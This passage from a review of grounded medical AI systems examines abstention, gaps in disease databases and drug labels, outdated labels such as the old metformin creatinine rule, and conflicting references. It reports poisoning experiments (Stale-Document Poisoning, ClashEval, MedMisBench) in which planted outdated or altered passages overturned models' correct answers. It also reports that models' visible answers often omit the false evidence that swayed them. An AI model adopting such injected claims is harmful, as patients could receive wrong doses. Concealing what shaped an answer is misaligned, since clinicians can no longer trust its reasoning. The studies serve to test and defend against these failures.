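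The researchers therefore built RINSE, a separate checker that runs in 36.5 milliseconds. It combines three measures: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. None of the six test collections was medical.

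A system that abstains whenever the retrieved passages do not contain enough information will also withhold some correct answers. The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly from insufficient passages, often because they had learned the answer in training. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence in its answer. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%. With this method, a developer can also set how often the system answers.

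The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *t* times as much harm as a right one does good, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{t}{1+t}.$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (*t* = 9), the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. In the *CLADE* tests, the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models were right in 45% to 59% of the answers they gave from passages that named only the disease family. At 59%, answering does more good than harm on average only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, an assumption that is hard to defend when the question is whether a drug is dangerous.

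The missing fact may also be about the patient. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used a language model to remove essential details from medical exam questions. Even highly accurate models often answered anyway. Giving models an explicit option to abstain made them more cautious than removing the details did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. But the option also made models less certain about complete questions, so part of the added caution is misplaced.

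A system can also look further before it refuses. According to *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025), the British clinical platform iatroX first searches UK guidelines. If its confidence scores are low, it extends the search to other published sources, and if they stay low, it declines to answer. This works only if the scores fall when the answer is missing, and scores that measure the relevance of the passages can stay high even then. When a system declines to answer, Rayeed and colleagues recommend that it name the source it checked, so that the doctor knows not to search there again.

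### Diseases and symptoms missing from the databases

A ranked list drawn from a database cannot include a disease that is absent from it. The software calculates a score for each recorded disease and sorts the scores. A disease without a record gets no score, and some other disease tops the list however badly it fits. If the database records the diseases of a share *c* of patients, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy for all patients}=c\times\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy for patients with recorded diseases}.$$

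If, for example, a database covers the diseases of 80% of patients, and a program includes the right disease in its top five for 60% of those patients, its overall top-5 accuracy is 48%. A longer list could raise the overall figure to at most 80%. Benchmarks don't measure this loss because their patients already have a diagnosis, usually one with an OMIM or Orphanet code. A language model can add a disease missing from the database, either from memory or from a recent paper, but this doesn't help with a condition that nobody has described.

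A low score for the best match could be a sign that the database lacks the patient's disease. In the earlier example of a child with seizures, developmental delay and pale fundi, the findings have a total information content of 9.7. If the highest-ranked disease scores only 2.8, it leaves 71% of that information unexplained, and the software could report that no recorded disease fits well. But the score would be just as low if the database included the child's disease and left the pale fundi out of its record.

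Incomplete records of this kind seem to be common. According to *The visualization of Orphadata neurology phenotypes*, Orphanet's June 2022 data release listed signs and symptoms for 4,254 rare disorders. *Artificial intelligence and database for NGS-based diagnosis in rare disease* puts the number of diseases on Orphanet at 6,172, and *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* counted 9,348 in 2021, though the larger figure probably includes groups and subtypes. By either count, at least about three in ten diseases had no symptom list for software to compare with a patient's symptoms.

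The lists that do exist often lack detail. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a merged database of 9,260 diseases and 168,780 links to signs and symptoms, an average of 18 per disease. Only "more than half" of the links include how often the sign occurs. Software needs this figure to calculate how much a missing sign should count against a disease. A missing sign rules out the disease if every patient with the disease has that sign, but means very little if only 2% do.

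Connelly, Laraway and colleagues (2026), in *A custom phenotypic profile for Fanconi anemia*, measured the gaps in two databases' coverage of Fanconi anemia, an inherited disorder of DNA repair that leads to bone marrow failure and cancer. OMIM lists 215 HPO terms for the disease across 22 entries, and Orphanet lists 106 in one entry. Only 36 of the 285 distinct terms (12.6%) appear in both. The researchers then used a language model to extract terms from the clinical care guidelines and corrected the results by hand. Of the 264 terms in this profile, 161 (61%) were in neither database.

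A patient whose doctor follows the guidelines could therefore have many findings that match nothing in the disease's record. Exact matching probably overstates the disagreement, because two sources may use a general and a more specific term for the same sign. Software that gives credit for related terms would miss fewer of these matches. Fanconi anemia has its own foundation and published guidelines, though, and the records of less studied diseases may well be thinner.

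Evidence about gaps for particular populations is more indirect. Orphanet defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000 in Europe. The developers of the merged database made it more complete by extracting 4,258 symptom links for 144 diseases by hand from a Chinese compendium. Countries without such a compendium have to rely mainly on records compiled elsewhere. *ZebraMap*, a project to collect rare-disease case data, lists incomplete coverage, inconsistent standards and weak links to real patient records among the limits of Orphanet and the HPO.

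### Patients for whom the label gives no dose

A drug's label may cover most adults but give no dose for a particular patient. *FDA Approval of Orphan Drug Indications for Pediatric Patients, 2011-2023* (Kakkilaya, Shahzad and Bourgeois, 2024) examined 918 approved uses of 553 new drugs. Only 231 (25.2%) were labelled for children, and only 35 of those included newborns. Some of the other uses are for diseases that children rarely get, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

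US law lets the FDA require studies in children, but the results reach labels slowly. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, found that 64 of 117 drugs (54.7%) whose studies were due by the end of 2024 had the results on their labels. Among drugs with additions, approval for children took an average of 5.7 years to appear, and findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective took 8.3 years. If a label doesn't mention children, the drug may never have been studied in them, or a study may have found harm that hasn't yet been added, and a grounded system reading the label can't tell which.

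A medicine approved for children may still lack clear instructions for dosing them. *Evaluation of marketing authorization and labels of medicines* reports that 238 of 317 products approved for children in China (75.1%) gave clear pediatric dosing instructions. The share was higher in Russia (83.0%) and Brazil (88.1%).

Drug labels often warn about pregnancy without giving a dose. *A systematic review of pregnancy-related clinical intervention of drug regimens* identified 139 US labels that recommend some clinical action in pregnancy, of which 40 give an established dose. In the European Union, 8 of 20 such labels do. Many labels also lack human data. *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* reports that, for 290 drugs the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019, fewer than 20% of the new labels included such data on pregnancy and breastfeeding.

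Specialist databases don't always contain the answer. LactMed, a US reference on drugs and breastfeeding, listed 1,408 medications in 2018, and 54% of them had no safety data related to breastfeeding, according to *Breastfeeding Interruption and Resumption*. A search for one of these drugs would find the right entry, and a simple relevance check would accept it even though it has no safety data on breastfeeding.

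Many drug labels give no dose for patients on dialysis, only the words "not recommended". Touzot, Amato and colleagues (2025) report in *Prescription of off-label medications in patients on dialysis* that more than 80% of randomised trials exclude people with kidney failure, and that the evidence behind such wording is often limited. FDA slides likewise describe "minimal data" behind dosing instructions for severe kidney impairment and kidney failure. The original US label for sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, excluded patients with poor kidney function, but a later analysis of 20 studies and 514 dialysis patients supported its use. A system that searched only the original label would have advised against a drug that could have cured these patients' hepatitis C.

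Adding guidelines to the collection would not help much. According to *Drug prescription for patients treated by dialysis* (Combe, Shroff and colleagues, 2026), no recent KDIGO guideline covers prescribing for patients on dialysis. Children are worse off because there are too few of them to interest most drug companies. A European registry covering 35 countries included fewer than 3,000 children aged 14 or under who were receiving dialysis or living with a transplanted kidney. For a patient like the two-year-old on dialysis in the kidney case series, a grounded system can find small studies and report how closely their patients and dialysis settings resemble hers.

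## What happens when the source is out of date?

A source can also contain an answer that used to be right. Medical advice changes, and any of four delays can leave a grounded system giving the old advice:

- New evidence appears, but the reference has not changed yet.
- The reference has changed, but the system still searches an old copy.
- The knowledge base holds both versions, and the search returns the old one.
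- The model learned the old advice in training and now has to answer from a passage that gives the new advice.

### One patient under two metformin labels

Metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, leaves the body through the kidneys. It can build up in patients with poor kidney function and cause lactic acidosis, a rare but often fatal excess of acid in the blood. According to Patient Care Online, US labels used to rule the drug out for men with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more and for women with 1.4 or more.

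In April 2016 the FDA (2016) told manufacturers to base the rule on the estimated filtration rate (eGFR) instead, because it also accounts for characteristics such as age and sex. Patients with an eGFR below 30 mL/min/1.73 m² must not take metformin, and doctors should not normally start it between 30 and 45. If a patient already on the drug falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets* (2026), a label dated February 2026, has the same thresholds.

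Take a 40-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. For women with a creatinine above 0.7, the equation that US laboratories commonly use is

$$\text{eGFR}=142\times\left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.7}\right)^{-1.2}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}\times 1.012$$

A 40-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, twice the reference value of 0.7, has an eGFR of 142 × 2^−1.2 × 0.780 × 1.012, or about 49. The old label rules out metformin for her, but the new one allows it. A system that retrieves the old label will advise against a standard drug, even though its quotation is accurate and its citation is genuine.

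The old rule can also be too lenient. A 75-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.3 is under the old cut-off, but her eGFR is about 43, so the new label advises against starting the drug. The old label also mentioned "abnormal creatinine clearance", which might have stopped a careful doctor, but software that checked only creatinine would have approved the drug.

Silvio Inzucchi, one of the Yale doctors who had petitioned the FDA for the change, estimated that it would make 780,000 to 1.6 million more US patients eligible for metformin, according to diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People*.

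### Why labels lag behind the evidence

The FDA cited studies dating back to 2002 in support of wider use. Doctors petitioned for a change in October 2012 and April 2013, the agency announced its decision in April 2016, and by April 2017 it reported that labels reflected the change. Throughout those years, a system that copied the official label every night would still have given the old rule. *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels*, an older paper, describes the same lag in what labels report about clinical trials, drug interactions and how fast particular groups of patients clear a drug. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* gives the more recent example of hormone replacement therapy, whose boxed warnings still contained outdated information while they were being revised.

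A generic drug's manufacturer may revise its label only to copy a change in the brand-name label or when the FDA directs it to, according to Public Citizen, a US consumer group. The FDA tells these companies on its *Generic Drugs* page to make such changes promptly. But the brand-name company often stops selling the drug. In testimony on the FDA's labelling rules, Zieve cites a 2012 industry study in which 45% of generics sold had no brand-name version on the market. Since 2018 the FDA has run Project Renewal to revise out-of-date labels of widely used generic cancer drugs (Pink Sheet, *Oncology Drug Safety Is Key Focus In US FDA’s Generic Label Updates*).

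Researchers compared the side effects listed in 9,105 labels on DailyMed, the US government's public collection of drug labels. According to GaBI Journal, 77.9% of generic manufacturers had labels that differed from the brand's. Most differences were small, but the errors included out-of-date information and, in one case, text for the wrong drug.

The old metformin rule survives in NDCList's *Metformin Hydrochloride*, which reproduces a label that the repackager Direct Rx submitted to the FDA. The label still rules the drug out for women at a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, whereas the current rule is based on eGFR. If a doctor asks whether a woman with a creatinine of 1.4 can take metformin, both keyword and vector search would probably rank the outdated passage higher because it contains "creatinine" and "1.4 mg/dL" and so matches the question better.

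A search of research abstracts can return advice from different decades for the same question. The collection in *Contradictions in Context* (2025), for example, covers 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia and holds about 400,000 documents published between 1975 and 2025. General references can also be slow to update. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, who found that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not changed within a year of an FDA safety warning.

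### What an outdated passage does to a correct model

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how easily an old passage can mislead a model that already knows the current answer. They collected 317 cases in which official advice had changed, 87 of them medical. One medical case concerned the routine use of beta blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. For each case, they wrote a short passage with the old recommendation and another in the same format with the new one. They counted a model as "poisoned" only if it answered correctly without a passage and wrongly after reading the old passage.

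GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but got 74 of those wrong after reading a single outdated passage. Larger models were generally no safer. When instructed to follow the passage, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model abandoned 85%.

When the outdated passage had only a neutral heading with its year, it overturned 37% of one Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of one Llama model's. Telling the models to follow the passage if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these figures to 75% and 66%. Grounded systems usually include a similar instruction, so the higher figures may be closer to practice. In part of the study, the heading called the outdated passage "most current", which seems an unfair test, but this label made no detectable difference once the instruction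 was included.

The test passages were one sentence long, so they lacked the clues to its age that a real document might contain, such as a reference to an old trial. A system would also usually retrieve several passages, some of them current. The rates therefore don't predict how often a clinical product will give outdated advice, which also depends on how often its search returns an old passage without a newer one.

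Models followed the up-to-date passages in 97% to 100% of trials, so a current passage nearly always corrects outdated knowledge from training. Models need this correction for recent changes in medicine. All twelve models in the main comparison did almost perfectly on 33 medical reversals that were years old, but on recent reversals accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for a small Qwen model. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

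The model may have learned nothing about a newly approved drug, and Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about such drugs. Retrieval should help, but only after someone has added the new label to the knowledge base. Until then, a plain vector search returns the closest label it has, which may be for an older drug of the same class.

### Superseded guidelines

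In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from the differences between versions of a medical society's guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The models first answered from memory.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the other two wrong answers 2.9%. When it chose a wrong treatment, it chose the outdated one about five times in six, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give one in three. A small Llama model did so about two times in three. These mistakes are hard to notice because a doctor who trained under the old guideline may remember the same advice.

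Accuracy also fell steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. The researchers suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text because other documents have had less time to cite them. A model's stated cut-off date is therefore a poor indicator of which guidelines it handles accurately.

Guan and colleagues then gave two models ToolUniverse and Biomni, tools that can search biomedical papers. They also asked what the earlier version of each guideline had recommended, as someone reviewing an old treatment decision might.

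| Model | Search tool | Correct on the current guideline | Correct on the earlier guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5 scores higher here without tools than in the main test, probably because these figures leave out invalid and "I don't know" answers. Search helped GPT-5 with ToolUniverse but made little difference or did slight harm in the other three combinations. The models Ahmed and colleagues tested followed a current passage at least 97% of the time, but they were given one sentence containing the answer, whereas these agents had to find the right guideline among many documents. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent found the right guideline,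 but a web search added other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the final answer was wrong.

### Retracted papers and reclassified variants

Journals retract papers whose results they no longer trust. PubMed marks a retracted article, but a developer who downloaded the abstract before the retraction has an unmarked copy. Searching PubMed live avoids this if the software reads the mark as well as the abstract. Even a live search doesn't catch a review or guideline that relied on the retracted paper, because that document has not itself been retracted.

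Judgments about genetic variants change too. A laboratory may report a variant to ClinVar as uncertain and later, after seeing more patients or more healthy carriers, call it harmful or harmless. If a laboratory decides that a variant is harmless after developers have copied the data into the knowledge graph of a system such as RareSeek-R1, the graph may still link the variant to a disease. Such an error could be serious, because the graph helped most with variants.

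A reclassified variant also affects answers that a system has already given. Suppose a child's exome showed only an uncertain variant in 2024, and laboratories now agree it causes disease. Updating the database won't help her until someone reruns her case. A change to a drug label seldom needs this kind of follow-up, because the doctor will probably look up the drug again at the next prescription.

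### Keeping versions apart

The obvious control is to store a date with every passage, but the models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues made little use of dates. The researchers took 50 reversals and showed a model the same old passage twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and superseded the second. They measured the gap

$$G=R_{\text{valid}}-R_{\text{superseded}},$$

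where *R* is how often the model gives the old answer. A model that always gives the right answer for the date scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the date scores zero. With dates alone, the gap was small. When the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the large Llama model in 47, or in all 50 if the information came in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

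The metformin passage therefore needs a note that its creatinine rule stopped applying in April 2016, not just a year of publication. Someone has to find and record when each rule ended, which is much more work than copying a date from a file.

The date in the file may also not show how old its advice is. The A-S Medication Solutions label is dated 4 February 2026 overall and 20 May 2025 for its dosing section, yet its kidney thresholds go back to 2016. If a repackager filed the old text tomorrow, it would have the newest date in the collection. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking passages partly by date reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated passage.

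Deleting superseded versions removes the conflict before the text reaches the model. This works well for retracted papers and successive editions of one guideline, but it is harder for drug labels. Pediatric Trials Network (2026), in its instructions for finding a current label, warns that DailyMed may list several entries for the same drug. Each company's label has its own identifier and version number. Software that keeps the latest version under each identifier would keep both the A-S Medication Solutions label and the Direct Rx label, because neither formally replaces the other. To catch the difference, the software would have to compare the rules in labels for the same ingredient and alert a pharmacist when the rules conflict.

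Deletion also removes the history needed to judge a past decision, though the FDA's Drugs@FDA site keeps archived labels for US drugs. *ARCagent* (2026), which describes a system for questions about chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), argues instead that a knowledge base should include every version, even superseded ones, so that the system can detect and report conflicts between them. That seems sensible where guidelines from different bodies disagree. For a dose, a short warning that the rule changed in 2016 is safer than two rules side by side, because models readily follow whichever passage they read.

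A scheduled refresh shortens the delay between the reference and the system's copy. If regulators make *r* relevant changes a year and the software updates its copy every *T* years, the copy lacks on average

$$\frac{rT}{2}$$

changes at any moment. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* puts safety-related changes to US labels at hundreds a year. With 300 a year, a copy refreshed every three months would lack about 38 changes on average, and one refreshed weekly about three.

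A refresh can fail without anyone noticing. Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official web pages behind their 87 medical reversals, but captured only 39. The other 48 blocked the software or were unavailable. If a system keeps its old copy after such a failure, it looks the same to users as one that is up to date, so it needs to record when it last reached each source.

A system can also query the source when the question arrives. DrugClaw, described by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, does this with databases such as openFDA and leaves out any it can't reach. The researchers also scored how authoritative each system's citations were, giving full marks for an official label and half marks for some secondary databases. DrugClaw averaged 0.918 out of 1, about 0.1 ahead of the next best system. But the score doesn't measure whether the record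 is current, so a citation to the Direct Rx metformin label would earn full marks.

Finally, the system can show the doctor the date of the source. This makes a 2009 guideline easy to question, but it would not help with an old rule in a recently filed label, where the date might even reassure the doctor. It would be more useful to show when the rule took effect, when the system last checked the source, and whether another label for the same drug gives a different rule.

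## What happens when the source is wrong, or sources disagree?

A current drug reference can contain a mistake, and two current references can give different doses for the same patient. If the language model learned the correct dose in training but retrieves a different one, it has to answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Outdated text is a common cause, but misprints and disagreements between experts have the same effect, and checking the publication date won't reveal them.

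### The ClashEval experiment

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied such conflicts by deliberately putting errors into passages. They sampled 500 drug pages from UpToDate and had GPT-4o write a question about each page with an answer in milligrams, such as the maximum daily dose of a bladder drug. After a quality check, 249 drug questions remained. About 1,000 more questions covered news, Olympic records, dates, names and places.

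For each drug question, the researchers made ten false versions of the passage by multiplying the correct figure by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. Six models answered every question from memory and then again with a passage. The table covers the cases in which either the model's own answer or the passage was right, but not both:

| Model | Passage wrong: adopted its answer | Passage wrong: kept own right answer | Passage right: adopted its answer |
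| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave a third answer. GPT-4o repeated wrong passages about twice as often as Claude Opus, even though it topped a popular chatbot ranking at the time. These figures combine all six subjects, so the rates for drugs alone may differ.

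The models followed small changes more often than large ones. UpToDate gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. From memory, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It kept that answer when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched when the passage gave the correct 30 mg or a false 45 mg. The passage therefore corrected one error but could also introduce another. A model or a pharmacist is more likely to notice a tenfold misprint than a dose one and a half times too high, which looks ordinary.

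A model was also less likely to adopt the passage's answer when it was more confident in its own, as measured by the probability it assigned to the words of its unaided answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra probability, that likelihood fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model. But confidence is a rough guide to whether a dose is correct. GPT-4o gave its unaided answers on drugs an average probability of 82%, and only 58% of them were right.

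Wu and colleagues then compared the model's answers with and without the passage, and used whichever ranked higher in the model's own confidence. Among conflicts in which the passage was right half the time, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Wrong passages misled it less often (10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%), but it rejected correct passages more often (8.5%, up from 2.1%).

### Why neither rule is safe

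A developer who wants a simple rule has two to choose from, and each fails in one kind of conflict:

| Rule | Source right, model wrong | Source wrong, model right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the source | Corrects the model | Repeats the source's error |
| Follow the model's memory | Discards the correction | Avoids the source's error |

The better rule depends on how often each side is wrong. Suppose the source errs on a share *s* of questions and the model on a share *m*, and the errors are independent. Among questions on which exactly one of them is right, the source is the right one in a share

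$$\frac{(1-s)\,m}{(1-s)\,m+s\,(1-m)}.$$

In an invented example, a reference is wrong 1% of the time and a model is wrong 40% of the time. When the two disagree, the reference is right in 98.5% of cases, so following it makes sense. If the model improves and is wrong only 5% of the time, that figure drops to 84%. If the improved model uses a web search that is wrong 20% of the time instead of the reference, it drops to 17%. An instruction to follow the source can therefore help with one model and collection of sources and do harm with another. The example leaves out cases where the model learned the same error from the same reference, because then no conflict appears.

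*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a system gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for abstaining, any fixed rule's expected score changes linearly with the share of correct passages. The best possible score follows a curve that never falls below any of those lines. To achieve it, a system needs an estimate of how often its source is right and evidence about the particular answer.

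The amount of disagreement between a retrieved passage and the model is not evidence of whether the model's own answer is right. On general-knowledge questions where the passage was wrong, one published measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

Pham Van and Tran also reran ClashEval on a set in which 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. When Llama-3.1-8B simply read the documents, it gave about 40 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. Their own system, which weighs the two sides, reduced this excess to 29. A method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions reduced it to 9.5. But on the unaltered documents that method scored 54 points below their system, so its success came from the unusually high share of altered documents.

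### Newer models and medical questions

ClashEval tested models that are now old, and most of its questions were not medical. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical multiple-choice questions, adding one false sentence in support of a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers.

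When given false sentences, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its right answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 65.0%, although Gemini had the highest score without them. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly and made Gemini worse. Invented exceptions to a rule misled the models 64.1% of the time and altered thresholds 60.9%, compared with 20.9% for irrelevant but eye-catching details. This is a concern for dosing, where the rules consist largely of thresholds and exceptions.

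It is hard to say how much models have improved at this since 2024. GPT-5.4 did better here than GPT-4o did in ClashEval, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the two tests differ too much for either comparison to show much. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of outdated advice, GPT-5.5 gave up most of its correct medical answers when given one old passage. Newer models clearly have more medical knowledge, but these results don't show that they are reliably better at rejecting false medical statements.

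A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the answers and judged that 34 were wrong, drew on the false claim and could cause serious harm. A false sentence probably leads to a dangerous answer less often than this, because 75 of the 89 answers were wrong, a much higher share than in the benchmark as a whole.

Readers often cannot tell from a model's answer that a false sentence influenced it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of false sentence on 8,627 questions from the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after a sentence of invented evidence, and 49% of the time after a sentence that merely asserted the answer. In a subset of 1,153 questions, its visible answer omitted the invented evidence in 52% of cases and the bare assertion in 87%.

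A single added sentence only roughly imitates a retrieved document. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used real documents, averaging 2,347 words, that took opposite sides on 81 yes-or-no health questions. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time with no document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. With both, it was right 94.5% of the time when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second. GPT-4o is an old model, and some of the smaller models did not show this effect, but a medical answer should not depend on the order of search results.

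The wording of the question can also affect accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), one open model given harmful documents answered correctly 84.4% of the time when the question leaned towards the truth and 62.0% when it was neutral.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, in which reports of clinical trials had been deliberately falsified and some had absurd or dangerous conclusions. The nine models tested mostly accepted the falsified reports, and did so confidently. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, none had a rate of "uncertain" answers more than 13 percentage points higher for falsified reports than for genuine ones.

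### How much the references themselves differ

The researchers in these experiments knew which passage was wrong, but with real references it is often unclear whether either is. In *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations*, Bicalho, Soares and colleagues (2015) checked four references for 218 drugs from a Brazilian hospital. UpToDate had no advice on kidney impairment for 78 of them, DRUGDEX (part of Micromedex) for 96 and Medscape for 127.

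Agreement on whether any advice existed was only fair, with a kappa of 0.346. Agreement on the actual dose may well be lower, because this figure ignores what the advice was. The antibiotic amikacin, which can itself damage the kidneys, shows the problem. For a patient with a creatinine clearance of 22 mL per minute, the four references gave:

| Reference | Advice on amikacin |
| --- | --- |
| DRUGDEX | 12 to 15 mg per kg, two or three times a week |
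| Medscape | A dose every 48 hours |
| UpToDate | A dose every 24 hours |
| Brazil's national formulary | 30% to 70% of the usual dose, every 12 to 18 hours |

A grounded system could quote any of these accurately. The researchers consulted the references in 2014, so today's entries may differ, but the disagreement over the kidney specialists' answer keys suggests that the problem remains.

References on drug interactions differ at least as much. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together, the three listed 1,143 interacting drug pairs, but only 107 (9.4%) appeared in all three, and 799 (69.9%) in just one. For apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac, Micromedex rated the interaction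 major, Drugs.com moderate and Lexicomp minor.

Other comparisons also found disagreement between drug-interaction references. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, three databases had 18.9% of their interactions in common, and 110 interactions were rated mild in one database but severe in another. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* compared the British National Formulary with the Thesaurus, a French reference. Only 19% of the interactions listed as severe in the British National Formulary were in the top two categories of the Thesaurus.

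Part of the gap comes from different criteria for what deserves a warning. A database that lists more interactions may be more complete or merely more cautious, and these studies don't show which. Either way, when a hospital switches databases, the answers of any system that searches them will also change.

References also differ on off-label uses, a reason developers might turn to a compendium. *Off-label use information in electronic drug information resources* rated the doses consistent for 36 of 44 such uses in Lexi-Drugs and 10 of 27 in another reference, AHFS DI.

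Official labels can also conflict or contain errors. According to Bicalho and colleagues, an earlier study by Khanal and colleagues found that labels for different brands of the same drug contained inconsistent advice for kidney patients. The generic label mentioned earlier was more clearly wrong, since it contained text for a different drug. A system that identified the drug correctly would still have quoted that text with no sign of a problem.

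Genetic databases contain both errors and disagreements. When laboratories classify a variant differently, ClinVar flags the conflict but doesn't resolve it. If a developer copies only one classification per variant into a knowledge graph, the graph won't show that the laboratories disagreed.

Laboratories can also agree and be wrong. Several genetic variants that laboratories had reported as causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, turned out to be too common among healthy Black Americans to cause it. The comparison groups in early studies had included too few Black people to show this. A diagnostic system that searched the old records would have found real entries supporting a wrong diagnosis.

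### Ranking sources and consulting several

The simplest remedy is to rank the sources in advance, for example by placing an approved label above a web page. The software should base the rank on where it obtained a document, because the text is a poor guide to reliability. In *MedMisBench*, false claims attributed to a guideline or other authority overturned 69.5% of the models' correct answers, and plain unattributed statements overturned 65.2%. Claims attributed to the patient overturned only 18.5%. Warning the models that the added text might be false reduced the damage by 10 to 14 percentage points, which left most of it. Ranking also fails when the top source contains the error, and it can't resolve a disagreement between comparable sources, such as Micromedex and Lexicomp on diclofenac.

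Consulting several sources can reduce the effect of an error in one of them. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o four more related documents, it adopted wrong answers in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. Claude Opus improved less, and it became less likely to follow a correct passage (77.8%, down from 90.1%).

In *MedMisBench*, the models abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.4 only 4.2%, when they saw a true statement for the right option alongside false ones for all the others. A live search doesn't guarantee that a model will see a true statement. Even so, on one set of hard questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources cut the share of correct answers it abandoned from 81.5% to 16.1%. A smaller Gemini model still abandoned 40.7%.

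The sources also have to be independent. If three references are each wrong on 5% of doses and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong on the same dose only about 0.7% of the time. If all three copied the same label, they will all be wrong on the same 5%, and their agreement will make the errors look more certain. Repackagers' labels reproduce the manufacturer's text, so they and the manufacturer's label should count as one source.

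### Dose limits outside the model

A hard limit is a rule in ordinary software that blocks a dose whatever the model writes. Many hospital infusion pumps have hard limits, along with softer ones that a nurse can override. The ten multipliers *ClashEval* uses to alter doses would turn apixaban's usual 5 mg into 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7.5, 10, 15, 25 and 50 mg. A ceiling of 10 mg would stop the last three, which a model is most likely to reject anyway. A rule that allows only the adult doses on the US label (2.5, 5 and 10 mg) would stop nine of the ten.

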